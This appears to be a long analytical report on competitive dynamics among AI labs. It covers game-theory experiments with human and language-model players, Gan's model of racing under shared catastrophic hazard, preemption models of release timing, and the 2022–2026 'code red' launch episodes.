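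When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all teams would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour still spreads. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team that wins the prize.

If the prize is very distant, earnings in each round matter more than speed. Han and colleagues found that if the risk was also low, players could be too cautious for their collective good. They concluded that regulation could help or harm, depending on the risk and the length of the race.

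Fernández Domingos and Han adapted this model to their experiment. They added a fourth strategy after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent. The table shows which strategy dominates when players reliably copy whoever earns more.

| Strategy | First move | Later moves | Dominates at a maximum risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Safe | Safe | None of the three |
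| Always Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 10% |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Unsafe | Copies the opponent | 60% |
| Conditionally Safe | Safe | Copies the opponent | 90% |

Always Safe fails because a single Unsafe move beats it. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who opens with Unsafe and then stays Safe has only a 10% chance of a setback. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, that player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe.

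Conditionally Safe does well when the risk of a setback is 90% because losing the race then yields more points on average than winning it. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. The loser scores 16.6 points over nine rounds, while the winner can expect only 11.8. When the risk is 60%, the winner can expect 47.4, so opening with Unsafe is the better choice.

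This version of the model predicts Unsafe play 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at the three risk levels, whereas people chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to people's behaviour by assuming that players copied successful strategies less reliably and often tried strategies at random. But they chose the amount of randomness to fit the results, so the closer match shows only that a mixture of these strategies could produce roughly the observed rates. It doesn't show that people followed them.

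### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. They ran 30 races per model, ten at each risk level. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Most were small and cheap, although Pham and colleagues call them frontier models.

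The table compares people with the five models for which the paper gives full results by risk level. Each figure is the share of choices that were Unsafe, and the figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
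| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The two Claude models were more cautious on average. Over the first five rounds, Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 22% of the time. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate implies that it mostly chose Safe at 60% risk too. These are the best choices at each risk level if both players must follow the same fixed plan.

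People differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, but Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but didn't match the mix of strategies people used.

The models also responded to different things. When the researchers trained a separate program to predict each group's next choice, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. However, predictions for people were barely better than chance, so most of their behaviour remains unexplained.

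Instructions about risk affected the models' choices much more than people's own attitudes to risk affected theirs. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race. It never chose Unsafe at any risk level when the game was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time when the same rules came with a different story.

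Only the two OpenAI models played in races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. These results show no steady effect of adding competitors, and that effect can't be isolated because the payoffs changed too. When everyone chose Safe, each player earned a third of a point per round in three-player races but lost a fifth of a point per round in five-player races.

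Results for position in the race were also mixed. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a bold executive, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues point out that frequent Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, so this reversal does not show that leading caused the risk-taking.

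### What carries over to companies

In the experiment, a setback harms only the player who suffers it, whereas an AI accident could also harm rivals and the public. A lab that ignored harm to others would have less reason to be careful than these players did, although a shared danger can also lead rivals to slow down together. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a setback also wiped out a safe opponent's earnings. When the prize was close, their two thresholds stayed the same, because a safe player who was losing the race had almost no earnings to lose. That reasoning would not apply to a disaster that destroyed a company's existing business.

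Players also saw their opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. The experiment's strongest result depends on this kind of information, which labs mostly lack. A lab can see when a rival releases a model but not how much testing the rival skipped, so it may mistake speed for carelessness and respond to it, or fail to notice carelessness at all.

The players were individuals competing for £2 in a task that took about 20 minutes. A company has lawyers, engineers and directors who can argue over a decision for weeks, and it may care about its reputation long after one race ends. Larger stakes could make a company more careful or more desperate to win, and the experiment cannot show which. The AI models are no substitute for companies either, because a sentence about an executive's attitude can change most of the models' choices.

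Preregistered experiments on a different question support the idea that people can respond more to competitors than to risk. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents how much they would pay for an AI subscription for their teenage child. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. Telling parents that AI use could harm children's reasoning made them more pessimistic about its effects and raised the share who would prefer that no students used AI from 44% to 57%, but it barely changed what they would pay. Lab executives who keep racing while calling for limits on the whole industry may be in a similar position, although they can do far more than a parent to reduce the risk.

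## What makes three or more labs develop faster than they would together

In the experimental race, a setback hurt only the company that caused it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race in which a disaster at any one lab, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, destroys what all the labs hoped to earn. Three competing labs in the model take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of disaster along the way. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of disaster.

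Gan assumed the 18-month and 75% figures, so neither is a forecast. The model is more useful for showing why a lab deciding alone refuses delays that would benefit all the labs.

### What a month of delay is worth

Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research for the whole period, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Every lab's compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Better models also speed up research, so by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

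Cutting its research share delays a lab less than one might expect. A lab that goes from 50% to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, because it reaches the later stages when it has more compute. Even a lab that devotes only 0.06% to research finishes in 69 months, by which time it has about 2,900 times the compute it started with.

Delay gives labs more time to learn about safety, and a year of that learning cuts the hazard of every later model by about 64%. But a slower lab also uses each model for longer before replacing it, which gives that model more chances to cause a disaster.

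Gan combines these effects in V, the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay by every lab lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period). When all labs spend 50% on research, the extra safety knowledge removes 10.8% and the longer exposure adds back 2.6%, so V is a little over 8%. One month of delay therefore lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to about 73%. V shrinks as the labs slow down, because each month of delay leaves less danger for the next one to remove.

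### When a lab accepts the delay

Whether a lab waits another month depends on five quantities besides V:

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate, the value lost when a payoff arrives a month later | 0.25% a month |
| B | What each lab is worth if there is no disaster, whoever leads the market | 100 |
| Π | The prize, an extra amount for the lab that wins commercial leadership | 300 |
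| κ | How strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning | 0.075 a month |

Only the ratio of Π to B matters, so the values 100 and 300 were chosen for convenience. With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together. Their odds of winning stay the same, so the only downside is that every payoff arrives a month later. They should accept the delay if V is at least r, which is 0.25%.

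A lab deciding alone loses more by waiting. Before the delay, it expects to earn 200 if there is no disaster (100 plus a one-third chance of 300). Waiting a month reduces that by 0.25% through discounting. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces its expected earnings by another 5, or 2.5%. The total loss is 2.75%.

The lab also gets less safety from delaying, because it runs only one of the three development programmes and its delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by only V/3. A cut of 2.75% in cumulative hazard raises its expected payoff by about 2.75%, so it waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75%. V must therefore be at least 8.25%, which the paper rounds to 8.3%.

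For any number of labs, let π be the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). In the baseline it is 300/600, or 0.5. The loss from worse odds is then κ(N − 1)π/N, and the lab waits if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle, the smallest V at which it accepts another month. The baseline hurdle has three parts:

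| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Baseline, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.25 |

The hazard externality arises because a lab's delay protects all three labs, but the lab counts only its own protection. The contest part arises because any chance of winning that the lab gives up goes to its rivals, which is a loss for the lab but not for the industry. Together, the two effects make the racing hurdle 33 times as high as the hurdle under a common rule.

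### Racing and a common rule

Labs keep slowing down until V falls to their hurdle. The table shows where they stop in different versions of the model.

| Three labs | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
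| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 12-month limit represents a foreign competitor. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. With that limit, the three labs reduce risk by only 28 percentage points, compared with 69 under the unlimited rule.

The result also depends heavily on how much finishing early helps. If κ were half as large, perhaps because customers could easily switch to a better AI released later, racing labs would spend 8% on research and the chance of disaster would be 49%. If κ were twice as large, they would spend 95%, the maximum in the model, and the chance would be 81%.

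In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder version of the common rule that would cap the share of compute labs spend on capability research and have independent auditors verify it. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. By Gan's formulas, a 15% cap from the start of the 18-month period would stretch that period to about 25 months and lower the chance of disaster to about 58%. The two delays aren't directly comparable because the caps start at different stages, but both calculations suggest that a 15% cap would leave most of the danger in place.

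The common rule is best only for the labs. It gives no weight to customers who would wait years for better models, or to the losses a disaster would cause outside the industry. A government that counted both might choose a faster or a slower pace.

### Two labs, three labs and more

Adding a lab raises every lab's hurdle because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize falls from 60% of the industry's value with two labs to 43% with four, but this offsets only part of the rise in the hurdle. Here, each added lab brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed total among more firms.

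In the baseline, the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs, so each of five labs is less dangerous than each of two. This assumption isolates the effect of competition but is hard to defend as a description of real labs, because another lab training dangerous models probably adds danger. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed hazard, equal to its hazard in the three-lab case. The last three columns apply the paper's formulas to that version, and their research shares and chances of disaster are approximate.

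| Labs | Hurdle, same total hazard | Research share | Chance of disaster | Hurdle, fixed hazard per lab | Research share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% | 34% | 87% |

When each lab adds a fixed hazard, the hurdle peaks at three labs. In this case, a lab in a larger industry still bears as much of its own hazard, while the prize keeps shrinking relative to what the labs are worth without it. Each of five labs goes as slowly as each of two would, but the chance of disaster is much higher because there are more labs. More competitors therefore make the industry more dangerous in both versions, but they don't always make each lab faster.

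### Why the order of removal matters

How much of the danger comes from the contest and how much from the hazard externality depends on which one Gan removes first.

If speed no longer affects who wins, the hurdle falls from 8.25% to 0.75% and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 12%. The contest therefore appears to account for 91% of the 69-percentage-point difference in the chance of disaster between racing and the common rule.

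If Gan first makes each lab count all the harm its research does to the industry but leaves the contest in place, the hurdle falls to 2.75%, labs spend 3.1% on research, and the chance of disaster is 33%. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, which is only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects. The contest accounts for most of a lab's private cost of waiting, which is 2.75%. Because the lab also counts only a third of the benefit, V has to be three times that cost before it waits. Neither force alone produces anything close to 50% research, so a policy that made labs pay for the danger they impose on one another could do a lot of good even if they still competed for the same prize.

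### When one lab holds back

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In the model, a lab that slows down anyway reduces the danger, but by much less than a common rule would.

| One lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster | Chance if all labs used that share | Part of the common rule's gain |
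|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. Most of the drop in the risk of disaster comes from the first lab's own cut. By the paper's formulas, the risk would fall to about 61% if the rivals didn't react, and their reaction lowers it to 57%.

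The rivals slow down because they now have more to lose. The first lab is now unlikely to win, so each rival has about an even chance of the prize and expects to earn about 250 if there is no disaster, up from 200. Waiting a month lowers each rival's expected winnings by about 5.6, up from 5, but this is a smaller share of what it would lose in a disaster (2.25% instead of 2.5%).

Smaller acts of restraint don't always have this effect. When one of N equal labs slows down a little, its rivals slow down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, the same as the baseline ratio, so a very small cut produces almost no response. With four labs the threshold is 8, so at the baseline ratio a small cut by one lab would make the others speed up, unless they were already at the model's upper limit.

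A promise by every lab to follow the common rule would also fail without enforcement. At 0.06% research, another month of delay is worth 0.25%, far below the 8.25% that a lab deciding alone requires. Each lab would gain by speeding up again, whether or not it expected the others to keep the promise.

Anthropic exercised restraint in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in training its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay full automation of AI research by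 about two weeks if the company kept it throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates don't show whether any rival has slowed down in response.

### When every lab does more safety work

Gan's scenario moves customers' compute into safety work and keeps capability research at full speed. Competing labs would change that speed, because when all of them do more safety work, a month of delay removes less danger, so they can speed up.

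If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall to about 46% if they kept capability research at 50%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

Better safety methods have a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the chance of disaster would fall to 63%. But racing labs would increase capability research to 61%, which would raise the chance to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, labs lost between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by going faster.

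The extra safety work still lowers the danger in every case, but it doesn't remove the reason to race. In the model, the same is true of the voluntary White House accord on controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), because the accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

### Publishing every discovery

In the model, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace even without a common rule if every lab published all its capability findings immediately.

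With full publication, all labs would work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so no lab could improve its odds by doing more research. With three labs, each contributes a third of the research. If one lab does a little less, everyone arrives later and the hazard to everyone falls, but both effects are a third as large as if all three cut back together. The lab therefore weighs V/3 against r/3 and waits if V is at least r, which is the same condition as under the common rule. Removing only the prize would leave the labs at 0.33% research, while full publication would bring their average down to 0.06%.

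Real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, which multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.25 at the baseline κ. Labs also keep some research private, which can put one of them ahead. An open-weight release, for example, lets others use the model without necessarily revealing how its developer trained it.

The model leaves out the help that publication gives foreign competitors. For that reason, AI Futures Project considers publishing all AI research less attractive for the United States alone than as part of an international agreement. If the United States acts alone, it recommends publishing mainly the safety research that labs would be required to do. Labs would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because a lab that used its safety compute this way would do all the work itself and share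 the results with its rivals.

### How much depends on the assumptions

AI Futures Project gave the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies "for the sake of example", along with a 40% chance of disaster under strict regulation. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and used it to set how productive safety research is. That choice matters because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. If the research taught labs nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. If it were three-quarters as productive as assumed, racing labs would spend 95% on capability research and the chance of disaster would be 89%.

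Gan also chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% on research. The model therefore can't confirm that labs race at that speed, or that the contest is strong enough to make them. The assumed race requires a total of 8.25%, and the contest's 7.5% is what remains after subtracting discounting and the externality. Those two forces total 0.75%, so they can't explain such a race on their own if a month of delay is really worth more than 8%.

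A lower estimate of the danger weakens that conclusion. The next table compares the baseline with a version in which racing has a 25% chance of causing disaster. Gan readjusted κ and the productivity of safety research to match that 25% figure.

| | 75% chance when racing | 25% chance when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
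| Compute spent on research if speed did not affect who wins | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Compute spent on research if each lab counted all the harm it does to the industry | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if Gan removes it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

At 25%, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does. Below about 11.8%, the labs would spend more than 50% on research even if speed didn't affect who won, because a month of delay would be worth less than 0.75%. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, which would put the model below that threshold. Gan replies that the model's figure should be higher than such estimates, because it assumes that the period of rapid progress happens and that nobody slows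 it down. If 10% still seems more plausible, the implication is that impatience and the hazard externality are enough to cause a race.

The length of the period matters too. If full-speed development took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make spending 50% on research an equilibrium. With κ at its baseline value, labs would spend 95% on research in a 12-month period and 33% in a 36-month one.

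The labs also choose one research share at the start and can't change it. At full speed, three-quarters of the hazard falls in roughly the last three months, so a lab that could adjust would have reason to start fast and slow down near the end. AI Futures Project likewise prefers to concentrate any slowdown in the later stages, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. A common rule that changed over time might therefore achieve the same safety in less than 69 months. Fixed shares also prevent labs from reacting to a rival's lead or punishing a lab that breaks an agreement.

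Finally, labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers, because they receive payoffs only at the end. A real lab that moved compute from research to customers could sell more of its current service, which would offset some of the loss from slowing down. But it would also risk losing those customers to a competitor with a better AI model, so revenue could lead labs to develop either faster or slower.

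## How rivals affect the date of a release

A lab that delays releasing a trained model has more time to test and improve it, but a rival may release first and win customers who won't switch later.

### Why a lab releases before it is ready

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Each firm gains by waiting but loses if the other moves first, so each has a reason to move slightly earlier than its rival. With two firms, this pushes the first adoption earlier until adopting first is no more profitable than adopting second.

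Suppose two labs have each trained a model that gets better with further work. Each model would be worth 10 if released in month 1, 20 in month 2, and so on up to 120 in month 12, when it stops improving. The lab that releases first earns 75% of its model's value, and the lab that releases second earns 25% of its own model's value. If they release in the same month, each earns 50% of its model's value. Once one lab has released, the other has no reason to hurry, so it releases in month 12.

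| Month of the first release | First lab earns | Second lab earns |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 82.5 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 30 |

If both labs waited until month 12, each would earn 60. But a lab that expects its rival to wait that long can earn 82.5 by releasing in month 11. The rival can foresee this and would rather release in month 10, and repeating this reasoning moves the date back to month 4. One lab then releases eight months before its model is finished, and each earns 30, half of what they would have earned by waiting.

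A smaller advantage from going first can remove the pressure to release early. If the first lab earned only 54% of its model's value, releasing in month 11 would bring in 59.4, less than the 60 from waiting. Fudenberg and Tirole similarly found that firms can all wait until a late date when the gain from preemption is small enough. They also found that payoffs don't generally equalise among more than two firms, so the two-lab example is only a rough guide to a race among seven labs.

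Real labs don't know when their rivals will release. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) extends this kind of game to firms whose private information changes over time. In the example, a lab in month 8 can release now and earn 60, or work for another month and earn 67.5 if its rival doesn't release in that time, but only 30 if it does. The lab should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance of a rival release that month is below 20%. By month 11 the limit has fallen to 12.5%, because the lab has more to lose. A rumour about a competitor's launch could therefore bring forward the release of a nearly finished model but have no effect on one that is far from ready.

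### A model of AI release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this reasoning to two AI developers. In its numerical example, if a developer has no rival, it releases its model at time 2.40, when the model has reached 91% of its maximum quality. If there is a rival and whoever releases first gets 70% of the market, the first release comes at time 0.38, at only 32% of maximum quality. The units of time are arbitrary, so the example shows that competition shortens testing, but not by how many months.

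Two of Qi's other conclusions don't follow from the preprint's equations. Qi concludes that both developers release at time 0.38, but the second would earn more by waiting until 2.40. Qi also argues that a mandatory wait between announcing a model and releasing it would backfire, because developers would announce earlier and freeze a worse model. But the wait reduces the payoffs from going first and second by the same proportion, so it gives neither developer a reason to announce earlier. They would freeze the same model and release it later.

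Qi's case for a minimum standard is stronger. In the example with months, suppose a rule prevents any release before month 8. Both labs then release in month 8 and earn 40 each, because a lab that let the other release alone would earn only 30. Both earn more than in the unrestricted race, and their customers get better models. Preemption in that race put their releases eight months apart, so simultaneous launches are not a clear sign of preemption.

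### Learning from a rival's release

A release can also show rivals what might go wrong with their own systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it first and decide later. A firm that releases an unsafe system causes harm in that period and then withdraws it. The firms may release too early to be first, or too late because each hopes to learn from the other's release.

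Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period when it has no competitor, and an unsafe one costs its owner 100. Each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, so a lab that releases now, alone, loses 10 on average in the first period. Labs that release together split the gains and losses. A lab that releases a safe system first keeps 80% of the market if its rival enters later. Testing is perfect, so a lab that waits never releases an unsafe system.

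The table shows what a lab expects to earn over two periods. With identical risks, either both systems are safe or neither is.

| Lab | Rival | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now | Releases now | 29.9 | 17.5 |
| Waits | Releases now | 28.8 | 9.0 |
| Releases now | Waits | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| Waits | Waits | 34.9 | 22.5 |

When two labs' risks are unrelated, each lab does best to copy the other. Both may release now for fear that the other will release first, but if each trusts the other to wait, both can wait and earn more. When the risks are identical, releasing now is better whatever the rival does, so both release now and earn 17.5 instead of the 22.5 they would earn if both waited. Similar risks encourage early release because being first matters only if the rival also has a safe system to sell, and the chance that both systems are safe rises from 20% when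 the risks are unrelated to 45% when they are identical.

Similarity can have the opposite effect when testing is unreliable. Suppose each system has a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first lab to release keeps 60% of the market. If the systems are identical, a rival's release shows for certain whether a lab's own system is safe. If the rival releases, a lab earns 16 by waiting and 10 by releasing. If the rival waits, the lab earns 6.9 by waiting and 4 by releasing. Both labs therefore wait for the other to go first and earn 6.9 each, although they would earn 10 each by releasing together. If the risks are unrelated, a lab that waits while its rival releases learns nothing and earns only 19, so both labs could release together and earn 22 each.

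Greater similarity therefore tends to worsen whichever problem the labs already have. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the problem changes from rushing to excessive waiting, until the risk is so high that no firm would release early anyway. Waiting is excessive here if it reduces the firms' combined profits. The same delay may be good for society if an unsafe system does much more damage to the public than its owner has to pay for.

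Frontier labs use similar methods, so a lab that waits for a rival to release first can learn from the rival's accidents. Waiting is more useful for finding obvious faults than rare or hidden ones, because customers may take months to notice, for example, that a model misreports what it has done. Withdrawing the model then doesn't repair a computer system that someone has already used it to attack.

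### When everyone shares the disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches its finding that a larger shared disaster doesn't deter labs by comparing the payoffs from deploying first and second. Let V be the value of AGI if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, D each lab's loss in a disaster and I the cost of deploying. The lab that goes second gets a share S of the value. The two payoffs are then:

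Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives (1 − 2S)πV − I. The term with D cancels because it is the same in both. With V at 100, π at 80%, D at 1,000, I at 20 and S at 0, the leader expects to lose 140 and the follower 200. Each lab therefore prefers leading by 60, and the difference would still be 60 if the disaster were ten times as bad. The paper calls the range in which labs deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region".

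This comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the lab doesn't. If both hold back, each gets 0 rather than losing 140. A lab that waits risks losing 200, so it should deploy only if it thinks its rival is at least 70% likely to deploy. If D rises to 5,000, that threshold rises to 94%. The size of the disaster therefore affects the decision unless the lab is certain that its rival will deploy.

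The danger may also depend on which lab goes first. The paper includes a version in which each lab believes its own system is safer. If a lab puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%, its preference for leading grows from 60 to 110, and a larger D increases it further. If both labs believe their own system is safer, both will hurry, although at least one of them is wrong.

The result also depends on the winner taking almost all the value. If the follower gets 40% of the value, following is better by 4 and neither lab has a reason to rush. Several frontier labs earn billions at the same time, so the model fits a final, decisive deployment better than the ordinary product releases of 2025 and 2026.

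### Google and OpenAI declare a "code red"

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but didn't open it to the general public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search, according to Fortune (2025). Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

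Google had the underlying technology long before it released a chatbot, so a rival's launch probably explains the release date better than technical readiness does. Google also hurried after losing first place, unlike the second lab in the example with months, whose earnings didn't depend on how long it waited to release. Every month without a chatbot gave ChatGPT more time to attract Google's users.

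Three years later the roles reversed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and on December 1 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo to staff in response to the competition. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

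OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Sun (2025) cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release from later in the month to December 9. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). OpenAI executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3, saying they had worked on it for many months (Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025)).

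Both accounts can be true, since a lab can spend months developing a model and then release it two weeks early. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that selected customers had tested the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably finished it before the memo. But testing that began several weeks before the December 11 release could have started before or after Gemini 3 came out. If The Verge was right, the original date was also in December, so OpenAI moved the release forward by less than three weeks.

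The phrase "code red" is weak evidence by itself. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer said the company had used it several times before to make staff concentrate on one task. Employees reportedly asked for time to improve the model in general, so their request doesn't show that OpenAI skipped safety tests. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

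### Launches on the same day

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly made announcements on the same day in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Previewed GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3 |
| September 22 | Released Claude Opus 5.5 | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 28 | Released Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
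| October 7 | Released Claude Haiku 5.5 | Added an interactive interface to GPT-6 |

OpenAI and Anthropic released models about an hour and a half apart on September 22. *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI went first, while the headline *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters with two cheaper GPT-6* (Riley, 2026) implies that Anthropic did. The second company could not have built and tested a model in that time. At most, it had a finished model ready and timed the release to respond, or it knew of its rival's plans in advance.

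The shared launch dates could also be a coincidence. There were 27 weekdays from September 1 to October 7. Anthropic launched products on four of them and OpenAI on three, and both companies launched on two of the same days. If each had picked weekdays at random, they would have shared two or more days about 5% of the time. The true chance is higher, because companies tend to avoid Mondays and Fridays and because this period drew attention because of its matches.

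Qi treats an earlier cluster of releases, in which OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released leading models between November 12 and 24, 2025, as confirmation of the preprint's model. But in that model the second developer should wait, so the cluster fits a shared influence better, such as the end of the year, a common supply of new chips or a wish not to leave a rival alone in the news. Qi also notes that 29 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those are gaps between OpenAI's own models, so they don't measure how quickly rivals respond to each other.

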